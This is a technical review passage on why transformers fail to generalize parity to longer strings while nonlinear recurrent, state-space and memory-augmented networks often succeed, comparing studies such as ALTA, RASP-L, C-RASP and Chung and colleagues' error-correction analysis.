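All three compiled networks answer every test string correctly. To find how much of each program can be learned from strings of 0 to 20 bits, Shaw and colleagues deleted every rule and position label that those strings never use, then tested what remained on strings of up to 40 bits. They also trained networks on each program's steps. They ran the program on the training strings, recorded the values entering and leaving the feedforward part at every position and layer, and trained that part to produce the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. The compiler supplied the other weights. The pruned programs and the trained networks failed on the same kinds of strings. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy in percent, with one column for each program.

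| Test strings | Sum + Modulo | Sequential (Absolute) | Sequential (Relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More than 20 bits | 78 | 52 | 100 |
| More than twenty 1s | 50 | 51 | 100 |

The relative program already uses all seven of its rules on short strings, so it needs no new ones at length 40. The absolute program, however, has no usable label for position 21, and Sum + Modulo has no entry for a count of 21.

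A network would score 78 percent if it were right on 56 percent of the longer strings and guessed on the rest. Shaw and colleagues used about equal numbers of strings for each count of 1s, so the test set contained many strings with more than twenty 1s. On uniformly random bits, the same rule would average about 95 percent over lengths 21 to 40 but would be at chance by length 100. This length-specific shortcut would therefore have passed a test on random bits that stopped at twice the training length.

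Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on only the strings and their correct outputs. They varied the number of layers, whether the layers shared weights, and whether the network encoded relative or absolute positions. Every version scored 100 percent on strings up to length 20.

| Network | Relative: more than 20 bits | Relative: more than twenty 1s | Absolute: more than 20 bits | Absolute: more than twenty 1s |
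|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, separate weights | 60 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| 8 layers, shared weights | 65 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| 40 layers, separate weights | 55 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| 40 layers, shared weights | 54 | 48 | 52 | 51 |

The networks with relative positions generalized somewhat to longer strings, but only to those with no more 1s than the training strings. On strings with slightly more than twenty 1s, each network gave the same answer, odd or even, for nearly every string. Accuracy plotted against the number of 1s therefore swings between 0 and 100 percent, and the average over all counts is near 50. That average comes from repeating a fixed answer rather than guessing at random, because these counts were outside the lookup table the networks had learned. The networks with absolute positions did not generalize to longer strings at all.

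The 40-layer networks with shared weights and relative positions scored 54 percent, although they had enough layers to run the relative sequential program, which takes at most 39 steps on the test strings. That program has 7 rules and the pruned Sum + Modulo has 31, so a preference for few rules should have favoured the sequential program. Shaw and colleagues conclude that training produced behaviour closer to the program that needs the fewest layers. The table gives only one accuracy for each configuration, so differences such as that between 54 and 60 percent may be partly luck, but no configuration came near the sequential program's 100 percent.

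### Counting inside and outside the training range

To look for a counting shortcut, Chi and colleagues trained on uniformly random bits and tested on strings in which each bit was 1 with a different probability. The table gives the plain transformer's accuracy in percent.

| Chance that a bit is 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 40 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.8 | 77.2 |
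| Lengths 41–500 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

The drop to 77.2 percent happens at a length the network had trained on. With a 90 percent chance of a 1, a 40-bit string typically has about thirty-six 1s, and fewer than one in ten million uniformly random strings of that length have that many. A network that had learned the two-state machine would still classify these strings correctly. Chi and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the transformer adds up the bits and has learned the parity only of sums that appeared in training.

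The results on longer strings fit that account less well. If the network counted the 1s up to 40 regardless of length, it would be right on most strings with few 1s. Its accuracy over lengths 41 to 500 would average about 90 percent when each symbol had a 10 percent chance of being a 1, and about 60 percent when the chance was 30 percent. The transformer scored 50.1 and 49.7 percent, so its rule must have depended on the length as well as the count. One plausible reason is that attention which averages over the whole string produces the fraction of 1s, and the count can be recovered from that fraction only if the length is also known. Sum + Modulo avoids this by giving the 0s no weight.

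The networks in ALTA that did generalize to strings with more 1s than they saw in training had different training data, in which the number of 1s was spread evenly. This data includes many strings with few 1s at each length, which may have led the networks to learn a rule that ignores the 0s. No experiment has separated the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

### Trouble reaching a given position

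Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, attribute the failure to a different weakness. They argue that attention is good at finding an item by its content, as when it links a pronoun to an earlier name, but bad at random access, which means fetching the item at a given position, such as the 23rd bit.

Ebrahimi and colleagues studied small pretrained language models that write out the running parity after the string. To write the 23rd value, such a model needs the 22nd value, which it has just written, and the 23rd bit of the input. They trained the models on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. For a 40-bit string, they mapped which inputs influenced each output. The model used the correct bit for the first 20 outputs but used scattered, incorrect positions after that.

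They then put a random word before each bit and the same word before the matching output, so that a model could find the bit by looking for the word. Accuracy stayed perfect up to 60 bits. When they used the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of random words, the models failed on longer strings, which contain numbers above 20 not seen in training. Repeating a single symbol at every position did not help, and neither did a cycle of ten colour names, which gives several positions the same label. Random words did not help models trained from scratch, so the method relies on a skill that the pretrained models had learned from ordinary text.

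Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude models that answer without writing out steps. Such a model does a fixed amount of computation for its answer however long the string is, which they treat as a separate difficulty. Their experiments therefore support the random-access account only for models that write out steps.

ALTA describes a sequential program with absolute positions that fails past length 20 because it cannot look up position 21. This is a random-access failure in a network that answers at once. Under both the count explanation and the position explanation, training fixes a response for each count or position that occurs in it and leaves the next one undefined. The explanations differ on a 40-bit string with five 1s. The network should answer correctly if the obstacle is the count, because it has seen five 1s many times, but fail if the obstacle is the position. In ALTA, networks with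 relative positions did well on such strings and those with absolute positions did not, so each explanation holds for some networks.

### The RASP-L conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will still solve on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The method is based on RASP, an earlier programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change each position separately, as a feedforward layer does, and others select positions and combine their values, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

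Zhou and colleagues cut the language down to operations they expected a transformer to learn, and called the result RASP-L. Its variables are eight-bit integers, which stop at 127. A program may compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but it may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the string. Their conjecture is that a transformer trained until it fits its data will probably generalize in length under three conditions:

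- One transformer can compute the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the computation.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails on longer inputs.

Both natural methods for computing parity break the second condition. Updating a state bit by bit needs a loop. Adding up the bits and taking the parity of the sum (Sum + Modulo) needs numbers that grow with the string, and Zhou and colleagues saw no reason to expect a sum learned on short strings to work for larger totals. They could not write a parity program in RASP-L, but they did not prove that none exists. The pruning analysis in ALTA later gave a more formal reason to exclude Sum + Modulo, since training on any finite range of lengths leaves the rules for larger counts unused.

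They tested the conjecture by training transformers from scratch on four tasks with short programs and three without. The networks generalized to longer inputs on the four tasks with short programs. On a counting task, in which the network lists the numbers between two given ones, networks trained on sequences of 60 or more symbols were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. Networks trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols copied 50 without error. For parity without written steps, accuracy was no better than chance on strings five or more bits longer than the training strings.

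That last result also shows that untrained position encodings cannot be the whole cause of the failure. Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into each training input and shifted them at random, as developers of language models do, so the encoding of every position was trained. The networks still failed at parity on strings five bits longer than the training range. If the test bits were uniformly random, the networks also cannot have learned a plain table of the parity of each count of ones, because a table covering every count up to 40 would give the right answer on practically every random string of 45 bits.

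Parity is a weak test of the conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues already knew from earlier work that transformers fail on it. The tasks on which transformers succeed are better evidence, as are format changes that give a failing task a short program. ALTA casts some doubt on the proposed mechanism, in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. Its measure of simplicity, the number of rules, differs from program length in RASP-L, but transformers trained on parity did not learn the solution with fewer rules.

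### A formal version of the prediction

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. The learner's network can take strings up to length *n* as input, and the learner sees the correct output for every string up to half that length. Among the transformers that reproduce those outputs, it picks one that nearly minimizes a penalty, which grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions.

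Huang and colleagues then define a Limit Transformer, a mathematical object that works on inputs of every length. It may use two kinds of information about position. Periodic information repeats at a fixed interval, like the difference between odd and even places. Local information distinguishes only positions within a fixed distance of each other. They prove that the learner's choices are eventually correct up to length *n*, with a penalty that stays bounded, exactly when some Limit Transformer of this kind computes the task.

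To find out which tasks qualify, they use C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions that satisfy a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the results. A majority program, for example, counts the 1s and the 0s and checks which number is larger. Every C-RASP program with periodic and local position information has a matching Limit Transformer, so the guarantee applies to the task it computes.

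No such program computes parity, and the proof has two steps. The first covers programs that use no position information, running on strings of only 1s. Once such a string is long enough, each count in the program either grows by a fixed amount with every additional 1 or stays constant. The result of any comparison between sums of counts therefore stops changing beyond some length, so the program accepts all longer strings of 1s or rejects them all, whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

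The argument extends to programs that use periodic and local position information. Let *s* be a multiple of every period in the program and larger than its local reach, and suppose each 1 is padded with *s* zeros before it and *s* − 1 after it. With *s* = 2, three 1s become 001000100010. Every 1 then falls at the same point of every period and has only 0s within reach, so the position information is the same for all of them. A parity program would have to work on these padded strings too, so it could be converted into a program that tells even from odd numbers of 1s without position information, which the first step rules out.

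Deciding whether a string has even length looks similar to parity, but it is possible in C-RASP because periodic positional information marks every second position. The 1s in a parity string can fall anywhere, so these marks do not help determine whether their number is even.

The result for parity is slightly weaker than a prediction of failure. The theorem connecting the two formalisms translates C-RASP programs into Limit Transformers, not the reverse, so the lack of a program for parity removes the guarantee but does not prove that no Limit Transformer exists. Huang and colleagues also state that the theorem does not rule out generalization from length *n*/2 to length *n* on tasks outside the class. The guarantee itself holds only from some unknown length onward, and only for a learner that fits every short string perfectly, which ordinary training does not do.

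Their experiments tested whether having a C-RASP program predicts which tasks transformers generalize on after ordinary training. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, with learned position encodings or none, and measured accuracy at lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They chose the settings that did well up to length 100, which favours networks that generalize to longer strings. The results on eight algorithmic tasks matched the predictions, and parity was one of the tasks on which the transformers failed to generalize. On 17 regular languages, the transformers generalized on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other 4.

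Circuit classes predicted length generalization less well than C-RASP did. Transformers generalize to longer inputs on majority, which lies outside AC0, but fail to do so on addition and copying, which lie inside it. Parity lies outside both AC0 and C-RASP, so results on parity alone could not have shown which was the better predictor.

How these parity tests sample strings affects what a partial score would mean. Huang and colleagues drew strings so that, at each length, every number of 1s was equally likely. A network that had memorized the parity of every count up to 50 and guessed on higher counts would then score about 70 percent on lengths 101 to 150, compared with about 55 percent on uniformly random bits.

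### Position encodings and attention windows

The failures suggest different repairs, and each repair builds some knowledge of the task into the design. A design that contains more of the rule provides weaker evidence, when it succeeds, about what a model can learn through training.

Randomized positional encodings build very little knowledge of the task into the model. In the 2023 study by Ruoss and colleagues, each training string received an increasing but random selection of position numbers from a range much larger than its length. A 40-bit string might carry numbers such as 12, 57 and 301, so the numbers in long test strings were no longer new to the model. The best parity score was 52.6 percent. The gain was larger on binary addition, where Duan and colleagues report 64.5 percent with randomized positions and 54.3 percent without, drawing on two studies by Ruoss's team. The parity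 result fits the view that an unfamiliar count of ones is a separate obstacle from unfamiliar position numbers.

Duan and colleagues built much more into their transformer. They had it write the running parity bit by bit instead of answering at once, biased its attention towards a small sliding window of recent positions, and replaced position numbers with a short repeating cycle. They trained it on numbers up to 2²⁰ (about 20 binary digits) and tested it on numbers of up to 60 decimal digits (about 200 binary digits). Accuracy was 100 percent, counting a test string as correct only if every output bit was right. With the window in place, the model needed no position encoding for parity.

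The window removes nearly all of the difficulty. Each output depends only on the previous output and one input bit, so when the window contains just those two, the network only has to learn the four entries of the two-state machine's update table.

To avoid choosing the window by hand, Duan and colleagues added a method called attention bias calibration. They train an ordinary transformer until it is nearly perfect at short lengths, record where it attends, extend that pattern to greater lengths, and use it as a bias in further training. The method relies on the pattern continuing in the same way on longer strings, which is reasonable when attention moves along the string one place at a time. A network that computes parity in one go by averaging the whole string has no such step-by-step pattern to extend.

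### Layers that grow with the string

Chi and colleagues still had their transformer, RegularGPT, answer directly, but they changed how its layers combine information. With a chunk size of two, each position in the first layer combines its bit with the bit one place to the left. The next layer combines results two places apart, the next four, and so on. On 10110, the last position first holds the parity of bits 4 and 5, which is 1, then that of bits 2 to 5, which is 0, and finally that of all five, which is 1.

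All layers share their weights, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. A 40-bit string takes six layers and a 500-bit string takes nine, so the network handles the longer string by applying the same step three more times. It never has to represent a count larger than two. The table gives parity accuracy over three seeds, with training on strings of up to 40 bits and testing on strings of 41 to 500 bits.

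| Network | Best seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| RegularGPT, chunk size 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RegularGPT, chunk size 3 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Recurrent network | 100.0 | 98.9 |

With chunks of two, accuracy also stayed at 100 percent when Chi and colleagues varied the frequency of 1s from 10 to 90 percent. A model relying on a counting shortcut would have become less accurate.

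The design divides the string into parts, shares weights and uses the right number of layers. Training still has to find the operation that merges two results. With chunks of three it sometimes failed to, since a mean of 88.7 percent implies that at least one seed fell well short of perfect accuracy. The design also applies beyond parity, because any finite-state machine allows the effects of neighbouring pieces of a string to be merged in this way. On modular arithmetic, a harder task, the version with chunks of two averaged 82.6 percent and the version with chunks of three scored close to chance.

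RegularGPT also does worse on ordinary text than three transformers with position schemes meant for long texts. At the training length of 512 symbols, its best version had a perplexity of 26.4, while the other three had between 24.5 and 24.7.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also reuses layers, with the number of passes depending on the difficulty of the problem. Its parity solution runs a RASP-L program repeatedly, which adds the loop because RASP-L has no loops of its own. Training supervises only the answer after the final pass, and the network can take more passes on longer inputs. The paper reports that this method generalizes to longer inputs better than its baselines do.

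This schedule is the main difference from the failed 40-layer networks in ALTA. Those networks had shared weights and enough layers, but they ran all 40 layers on every string, so nothing in training linked the number of steps to the string's length. They could fit the data by counting in the first few layers. A looped transformer's designers supply that link, but unlike a window or a tournament tree, it does not specify which positions each step should read.

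Theoretical work since then has moved towards models that write out their steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) use frameworks of this kind in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* to show that, with standard positional encodings and a fixed set of symbols, such models cannot learn to generalize to longer inputs on any task outside TC0. Parity is in TC0, so this result does not determine whether they can do so on parity.

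Standard transformers that answer at once have barely improved on strings of 41 to 500 bits. Their best accuracy over several runs was 52.0 percent in 2022, then 52.3 and 52.6 percent in 2023. ALTA reported 65 percent, but its test stopped at twice the training length and contained many strings with few 1s. The gap between standard and looped designs remained in 2026 on the harder task of tracking five objects.

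## Recurrent and state-space models trained on short strings and tested on longer ones

Ordinary recurrent networks passed the 2022 parity test on strings of up to 500 bits, but transformers failed it. Among the newer linear recurrences, some stay accurate on parity strings more than sixteen times longer than their training strings, while others fail to learn parity even at the training lengths. Much of the difference depends on whether the model can multiply its state by a negative number, as the proofs require. The rest depends on what happens to small errors in the state and how each study measured accuracy.

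### Parity up to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues compared thirteen recurrent models on running parity. Training began with two-bit strings, and the length doubled, up to a maximum of 60, each time a network's accuracy on new strings stayed at 95 percent or more for five epochs in a row. They then tested each network on 2,000 new strings at every length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100, and recorded the longest length at which it was at least 90 percent accurate. To pass at length 1,000, a network that makes independent wrong flips at a constant rate can average at most one in about 9,000 bits.

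The researchers trained every model 81 times at each depth, using every combination of three state sizes, three learning rates, three learning-rate schedules and three seeds. They reported the best run, which the table shows for parity. Figures in brackets are means over the three seeds at the same settings, where published. "Fails" means that no run got through the training lengths.

| Network | Update to the state | One layer | Two layers |
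|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear, multipliers from 0 to 1 | Fails | 60 (60) |
| Negative Mamba | Linear, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| Mamba-3 | Linear, rotates and shrinks the state | 200 (167) | 300 (140) |
| AUSSM | Linear, rotates the state without shrinking it | 1,000 (533) | Fails |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear, negative multipliers allowed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear RNN | Linear, same matrix at every step | Fails | 100 (100) |
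| tanh RNN | Nonlinear | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| State-gated RNN | Nonlinear | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| Transformer | None (attention) | 60 | 60 |

Negative Mamba differs from Mamba only in its multipliers. Mamba multiplies a number in its state by *m*, while Negative Mamba multiplies it by 2*m* − 1, a change that Grazzi and colleagues proposed. Mamba-3 and AUSSM (adaptive unitary state-space model) use complex multipliers, which rotate the state, and a half turn is the same as multiplying by −1. The tanh RNN passes its new state through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The state-gated RNN scales its state by a factor that depends on the state itself.

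None of the 81 one-layer Mamba runs learned parity up to 60 bits. With two layers, Mamba learned parity at the training lengths but failed at 100 bits. A recurrence with positive multipliers cannot compute parity at every length, so the two-layer networks must have found a shortcut specific to the training lengths. The transformer, which had rotary position encoding and a start-of-string marker, did the same.

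The researchers chose the best of 81 runs by its score on the long test strings, so the high scores are somewhat optimistic and the failures are more convincing. Results can also vary widely with the seed. The one-layer AUSSM has a mean of 533 bits and a standard deviation of 451, which is what three seeds that reached 1,000, 500 and 100 bits would give. For Simple AUSSM, a reduced version with one layer, the published best is 300 but the published mean is 500. A mean cannot exceed the best, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

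The score is the longest length a network passes, even if it fails at a shorter one. Chiang and Cholak's transformer with one slightly wrong weight gives reversed answers at length 200 and correct ones at 400, so a network like it would score at least 400. Chung and colleagues also do not specify whether accuracy counts the answer after every bit or only the last one. If every answer counts, a network that is right for the first 800 bits and guesses for the next 200 still reaches 90 percent at length 1,000.

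### Why linear updates cannot repair errors

A recurrent network stores the parity as one or more numbers, and rounding and slightly wrong weights add a small error to them at each step. Chung and colleagues proved that a linear recurrence that keeps its even and odd states exactly in place cannot shrink these errors.

Consider a stretch of input that leaves the parity unchanged, such as two 1s in a row. Over that stretch, a linear recurrence replaces its state *h* with *Ah* + *b*, where *A* and *b* depend on the input but not on *h*. (Chung and colleagues call such recurrences affine, because the update also adds a constant.) Let *c*₀ be the state for even and *c*₁ the state for odd. If the recurrence returns each of them to itself, then

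*Ac*₀ + *b* = *c*₀ and *Ac*₁ + *b* = *c*₁

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *A*(*c*₁ − *c*₀) = *c*₁ − *c*₀, so the update leaves the gap between the two states unchanged. An error that pushes the state from *c*₀ towards *c*₁ is a fraction of that gap, so the update leaves the error unchanged too.

In the one-number recurrence that replaces *h* with 1 − *h* at every 1, the even state is 0 and the odd state is 1. If an error moves the even state to 0.1, the next 1 takes it to 0.9 and the 1 after that takes it back to 0.1. A multiplier closer to zero would shrink the error, but it would also shrink the gap between the two states by the same factor, so they would be no easier to tell apart.

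A nonlinear network can shrink an error in its state while keeping the two values that represent parity apart. Suppose a unit holds its value by replacing *h* with tanh(3*h*) at each step. The unit then has resting values near 0.9949 and −0.9949. If an error moves it from the upper value to 0.9, the next two steps bring it to 0.9910 and 0.9948. This works because the update is nearly flat around each resting value and steep in between, whereas a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

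The theorem also covers some networks that use several hidden states for one parity, such as the 2022 recurrent network with its four clusters. For these networks, it applies to the average even state and the average odd state, provided that the two averages differ.

A trained network adds a small new error at each step, and a linear recurrence carries all the earlier errors forward. If the errors push the state in one direction by an average of *d* on each pass through a stretch of input, they add up to *td* after *t* passes. If the states for even and odd parity are *M* apart, the network's state is halfway to the wrong one after *M*/(2*d*) passes, which is 500 passes for a gap of 1 and a push of 0.001.

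### Adding noise to the state

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Chung and colleagues added a little random noise to the state at step 20 and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same input. They tested one-layer networks on tracking three objects as they change places, not on parity. The table gives the typical size of the disturbance at a later step, relative to its initial size. That step is the longest length the network had passed, or 60 for Mamba, which never learned the task.

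| Network | Step | Remaining disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated RNN | 500 | 400 billion |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 0.000005 |

The two nonlinear networks removed almost all of the disturbance, most of it within tens of steps. The two Mamba models reduced it slowly, because their multipliers shrink everything in the state, including the differences that represent the order of the objects. The disturbance grew enormously in the token-gated RNN, a linear recurrence whose gates depend only on the input, but the model still passed at 500 steps because the distance between its states also grew.

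An error's size therefore matters only relative to the gap between states. The researchers measured this by dividing the spread of hidden states representing the same order of the objects by the smallest distance between different orders. This ratio stayed below one half in the nonlinear networks, but in the linear ones it either started above one half or rose past it. Across 107 runs, the step at which the ratio crossed one half correlated at 0.87, on logarithmic scales, with the longest length the network passed. The crossing usually came before the failure. At the longest length passed, the typical ratio was 0.97, so the trained networks tolerated about twice the spread that the simple halfway rule allows.

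This is good evidence for the account on the three-object task, but the corresponding measurement on parity is narrower. Chung and colleagues found that in Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN, stretches of input that leave the parity unchanged multiply an error by about 1, as the theorem predicts, so the error stays about the same size.

### Why parity forgives errors

Several linear recurrences passed parity at 1,000 bits even though they cannot correct errors, so Chung and colleagues describe parity as a weak test of error correction. Suppose a network stores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and reverses the sign at every 1. A multiplier of −0.99 shrinks the state, but after five hundred 1s its sign is still right. The answer stays right until another error grows as large as the remaining state. A constant error at each 1 cancels itself. If the update is −*h* + 0.01, two 1s in a row return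 the state to exactly *h*.

Parity also requires a network to distinguish only two states. If a network places *k* states evenly around a circle of radius *r*, an error of about *r* sin(π/*k*) is enough to reach the border with a neighbouring state. That distance is *r* for parity and *r*/2 for counting modulo 6.

The scores on the other tasks fit this explanation. Negative Mamba reached 1,000 bits on parity at both depths, but on counting modulo 6 and tracking three objects it reached only 100 steps with one layer and 200 with two. Gated DeltaNet also reached 1,000 on parity. With one layer it failed to learn either of the harder tasks, and with two it reached 100 and 200 steps. The tanh and state-gated networks reached 1,000 on all three tasks with every seed. A perfect parity score at 1,000 bits can therefore come from a network that corrects its errors or from one with enough room to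 tolerate them.

Some nonlinearities do not correct errors. Chung and colleagues replaced the tanh in the tanh RNN with other functions on the three-object task. RNNs using functions that act on single numbers in the state or on pairs of them, such as tanh and the maximum, all reached 1,000 steps. RNNs using either of two functions that rescale the whole state at once, one of them layer normalization, never learned the task. Most of the replacements had only three runs, compared with 81 for tanh, so a failure here is weaker evidence than a failure in the main table.

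### Scores too low to be guesses

In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent models on parity at length 128 and tested them at 128, 512 and 2,048. They focused mainly on the xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM built from two kinds of layer. One is a linear recurrence whose gates depend only on the input, and the other is a nonlinear recurrence whose gates also depend on its previous output. xLSTM[1:0] has only linear layers, and xLSTM[1:1] has equal numbers of each.

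The networks had two layers, and each published score is the best of five seeds. Several scores are far below 0.5. The table shows the published scores and, in brackets, the raw accuracy they would imply if they are chance-corrected.

| Network | Length 128 | Length 512 | Length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM[1:0] | 0.013 (50.7%) | 0.001 (50.1%) | 0.003 (50.2%) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.352 (67.6%) | 0.087 (54.4%) | 0.012 (50.6%) |
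| Gated DeltaNet, default | 0.060 (53.0%) | 0.014 (50.7%) | 0.003 (50.2%) |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative multipliers allowed | 1.000 (100%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.472 (73.6%) |
| xLSTM[1:1] | 1.000 (100%) | 1.000 (100%) | 1.000 (100%) |

These figures appear to be corrected for chance, although Hartl and colleagues call them accuracy and do not mention a correction. If they were raw accuracy on random strings, xLSTM[1:0] would be wrong on 997 of every 1,000 strings at length 2,048, which would require it to compute the parity and give the opposite answer. Because the published score is the best of five seeds, all five would have had to do this, and so would the default Gated DeltaNet. On the three-object task, guessing among the six possible orders gives 16.7 percent, but the same networks score as little as 0.3 percent. Chance correction would explain both results, because a guessing model then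 scores about 0 on either task.

A second pattern suggests that the scores also average over all positions, although the paper describes accuracy at the final position. Mamba-2's score times the string length is 45 at both length 128 and length 512. For the default Gated DeltaNet, the products are 8 and 7. A network that gives the correct running parity for the first 45 bits and then guesses would produce Mamba-2's two scores if the researchers averaged accuracy over all positions and corrected for chance. If they counted only the last answer, the same network would score zero at both lengths.

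The difference matters most for the score of 0.472, which corresponds to about 74 percent raw accuracy in either case. If the score describes final answers, the network still gets about three in four right at length 2,048. If it is an average over positions, the network could be perfect for about the first 970 bits and guess on the rest, in which case its final answer would be right only half the time.

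The training lengths are also unclear, because the main text describes strings of length 128 while the list of settings gives "up to 128". The perfect scores suggest that Hartl and colleagues included short strings or corrected the network after every bit, since the final answers alone provide almost no training signal on random 128-bit strings.

xLSTM[1:1] scored perfectly on strings sixteen times the training length. This agrees with the theorem on error correction, because the model's nonlinear layer can correct a disturbed state. The all-linear variant of xLSTM failed at the training length because its gates allow only positive multipliers.

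### Why Gated DeltaNet passes in one study and fails in another

Chung and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet generalized to 1,000 bits after training on strings of at most 60. Pert and colleagues trained it on lengths 1 to 40 and reported a mean accuracy of 53.4 percent on lengths 41 to 500. Hartl and colleagues found that it either failed at the training length or was perfectly accurate up to 512 bits, depending on the version.

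DeltaNet stores its memory as a matrix. At each step, it multiplies the old content along one direction of the matrix, called the key, by 1 − β, where β is a number computed from the input. Setting β = 1 erases the old content, and β = 2 reverses its sign, which is the update that parity needs. The default version limits β to the range from 0 to 1, so it can erase the old content but not reverse its sign. The alternative lets β go up to 2. The gated version also multiplies the whole matrix by a decay factor between 0 and 1.

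Chung and colleagues used the wider range, and their result agrees with Hartl and colleagues' for the same setting. Hartl and colleagues trained both versions the same way, so their comparison isolates the effect of β. Chung and colleagues also tested DeltaNet without the decay factor and with β between 0 and 1. It failed to learn parity at either depth, as did the related DeltaProduct. The gated version of DeltaProduct, with β up to 2, reached 1,000.

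Pert and colleagues report 53.4 percent accuracy on strings of up to 500 bits. This is about what the default setting would produce, and a network that can reverse its state should do much better, but that is a guess from the score alone. Their test used 512 strings at each of 460 lengths, so the standard error is about 0.1 points and the network did slightly better than guessing. A network that is always right up to length 71 and guesses after that would average 53.4 percent.

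The two sets of results for Gated DeltaNet with the wider range are also closer than they look. Chung and colleagues stopped testing at 1,000 bits, and Hartl and colleagues tested no length between 512 and 2,048, so both sets would fit a network that starts to fail at around 1,000 bits.

Allowing negative multipliers, the setting that decides the result on parity, made little difference to models that write code. Hartl and colleagues trained language models with 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts worked. The default Gated DeltaNet solved 14.9 percent of the problems, and the version with negative multipliers solved 13.1 percent. The best model, an xLSTM with one nonlinear layer in eight, solved 15.8 percent. On time series forecasting, negative multipliers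 helped at every model size. At 10 million parameters, they reduced the forecasting error from 0.817 to 0.764.

### An LSTM that scores 9 percent

The LSTM was perfect on parity in the 2022 study, and it scored 100 percent on lengths 41 to 500 with three seeds in tests by Pert and colleagues. But *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) reports that the best of ten LSTM seeds scored only 0.09 on lengths 41 to 120 after training on lengths 1 to 40.

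Their version of the task is much more demanding. The network reads the whole string and a separator, then writes one running parity for each bit. A 100-bit string counts as correct only if all 100 output symbols are right. In the usual test, the LSTM can forget each bit as soon as it has updated its parity. Here, the list of running parities contains exactly as much information as the string, so a network without any other memory has to keep all 100 bits in its state until the separator arrives.

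The low score therefore reflects a limit on memory and does not contradict the earlier results. It is also far above chance, since a random list of 41 symbols is right about once in two trillion tries. An LSTM that writes perfect lists up to length 47 and none beyond would average 0.09 over the 80 test lengths.

Faria and Candido Junior designed the task for networks with an external memory. A Neural Turing Machine learns to move reading and writing heads along a grid of memory cells. The researchers simplified it so that most of the work can run in parallel. In one trained network they inspected, a writing head stored each input symbol in the next free cell, and a reading head later read the same cells in order while the network wrote its output. Both the original and the simplified machine scored 1.00 on parity with their best seeds. For the longer test strings, the researchers enlarged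 the memory from 96 cells to 256.

The best seed's results don't show how much the runs varied. Across the study's six tasks, 55 percent of the simplified machine's runs and 35 percent of the original's were perfect at all test lengths. When the simplified machine failed, its accuracy often fell to zero between lengths 70 and 120. Faria and Candido Junior suggest that small errors in head movement build up, because a head that moves one cell to the right with a weight of 0.99 leaves a little of its attention behind at each step. They set movement weights below 0.01 to zero at test time, but this did not always prevent the failure.

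### Combining neighbouring pieces

A nonlinear recurrence can correct its errors, but it has to process the string one step at a time. Pert and colleagues' log-depth recurrent unit avoids this by merging neighbouring vectors in pairs, in rounds that share the same weights, until a single vector remains, much as Chi and colleagues' RegularGPT does. If a round has an odd number of vectors, the program adds an empty one, and merging with it leaves the other vector unchanged.

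The merging operation uses a small network to set how much of each of the two vectors to let through, then adds them. Pert and colleagues initialized it close to plain addition. Addition gives the same result however the terms are grouped, which lets a tree of merges reproduce what a step-by-step recurrence would compute. Parity also has this property, because wherever a string is cut, its parity is the parity of the sum of its parts' parities.

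The table shows their results for parity on lengths 41 to 500, as means over three seeds, after training on lengths 1 to 40.

| Network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-depth recurrent unit | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent network | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.4 | 0.3 |
| Transformer with ALiBi | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| Transformer with randomized RoPE | 49.9 | 0.0 |

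Parity was too easy a task to distinguish between merging operations. Pert and colleagues compared their merging operation with four others, including plain addition, and all five scored 100 percent on parity. On a modular arithmetic task, accuracy ranged from 32.6 percent for plain addition to 100 percent for their own operation. Plain addition works for parity probably because a second small network processes the vector after each merge, which only has to turn a sum of 2 back into 0.

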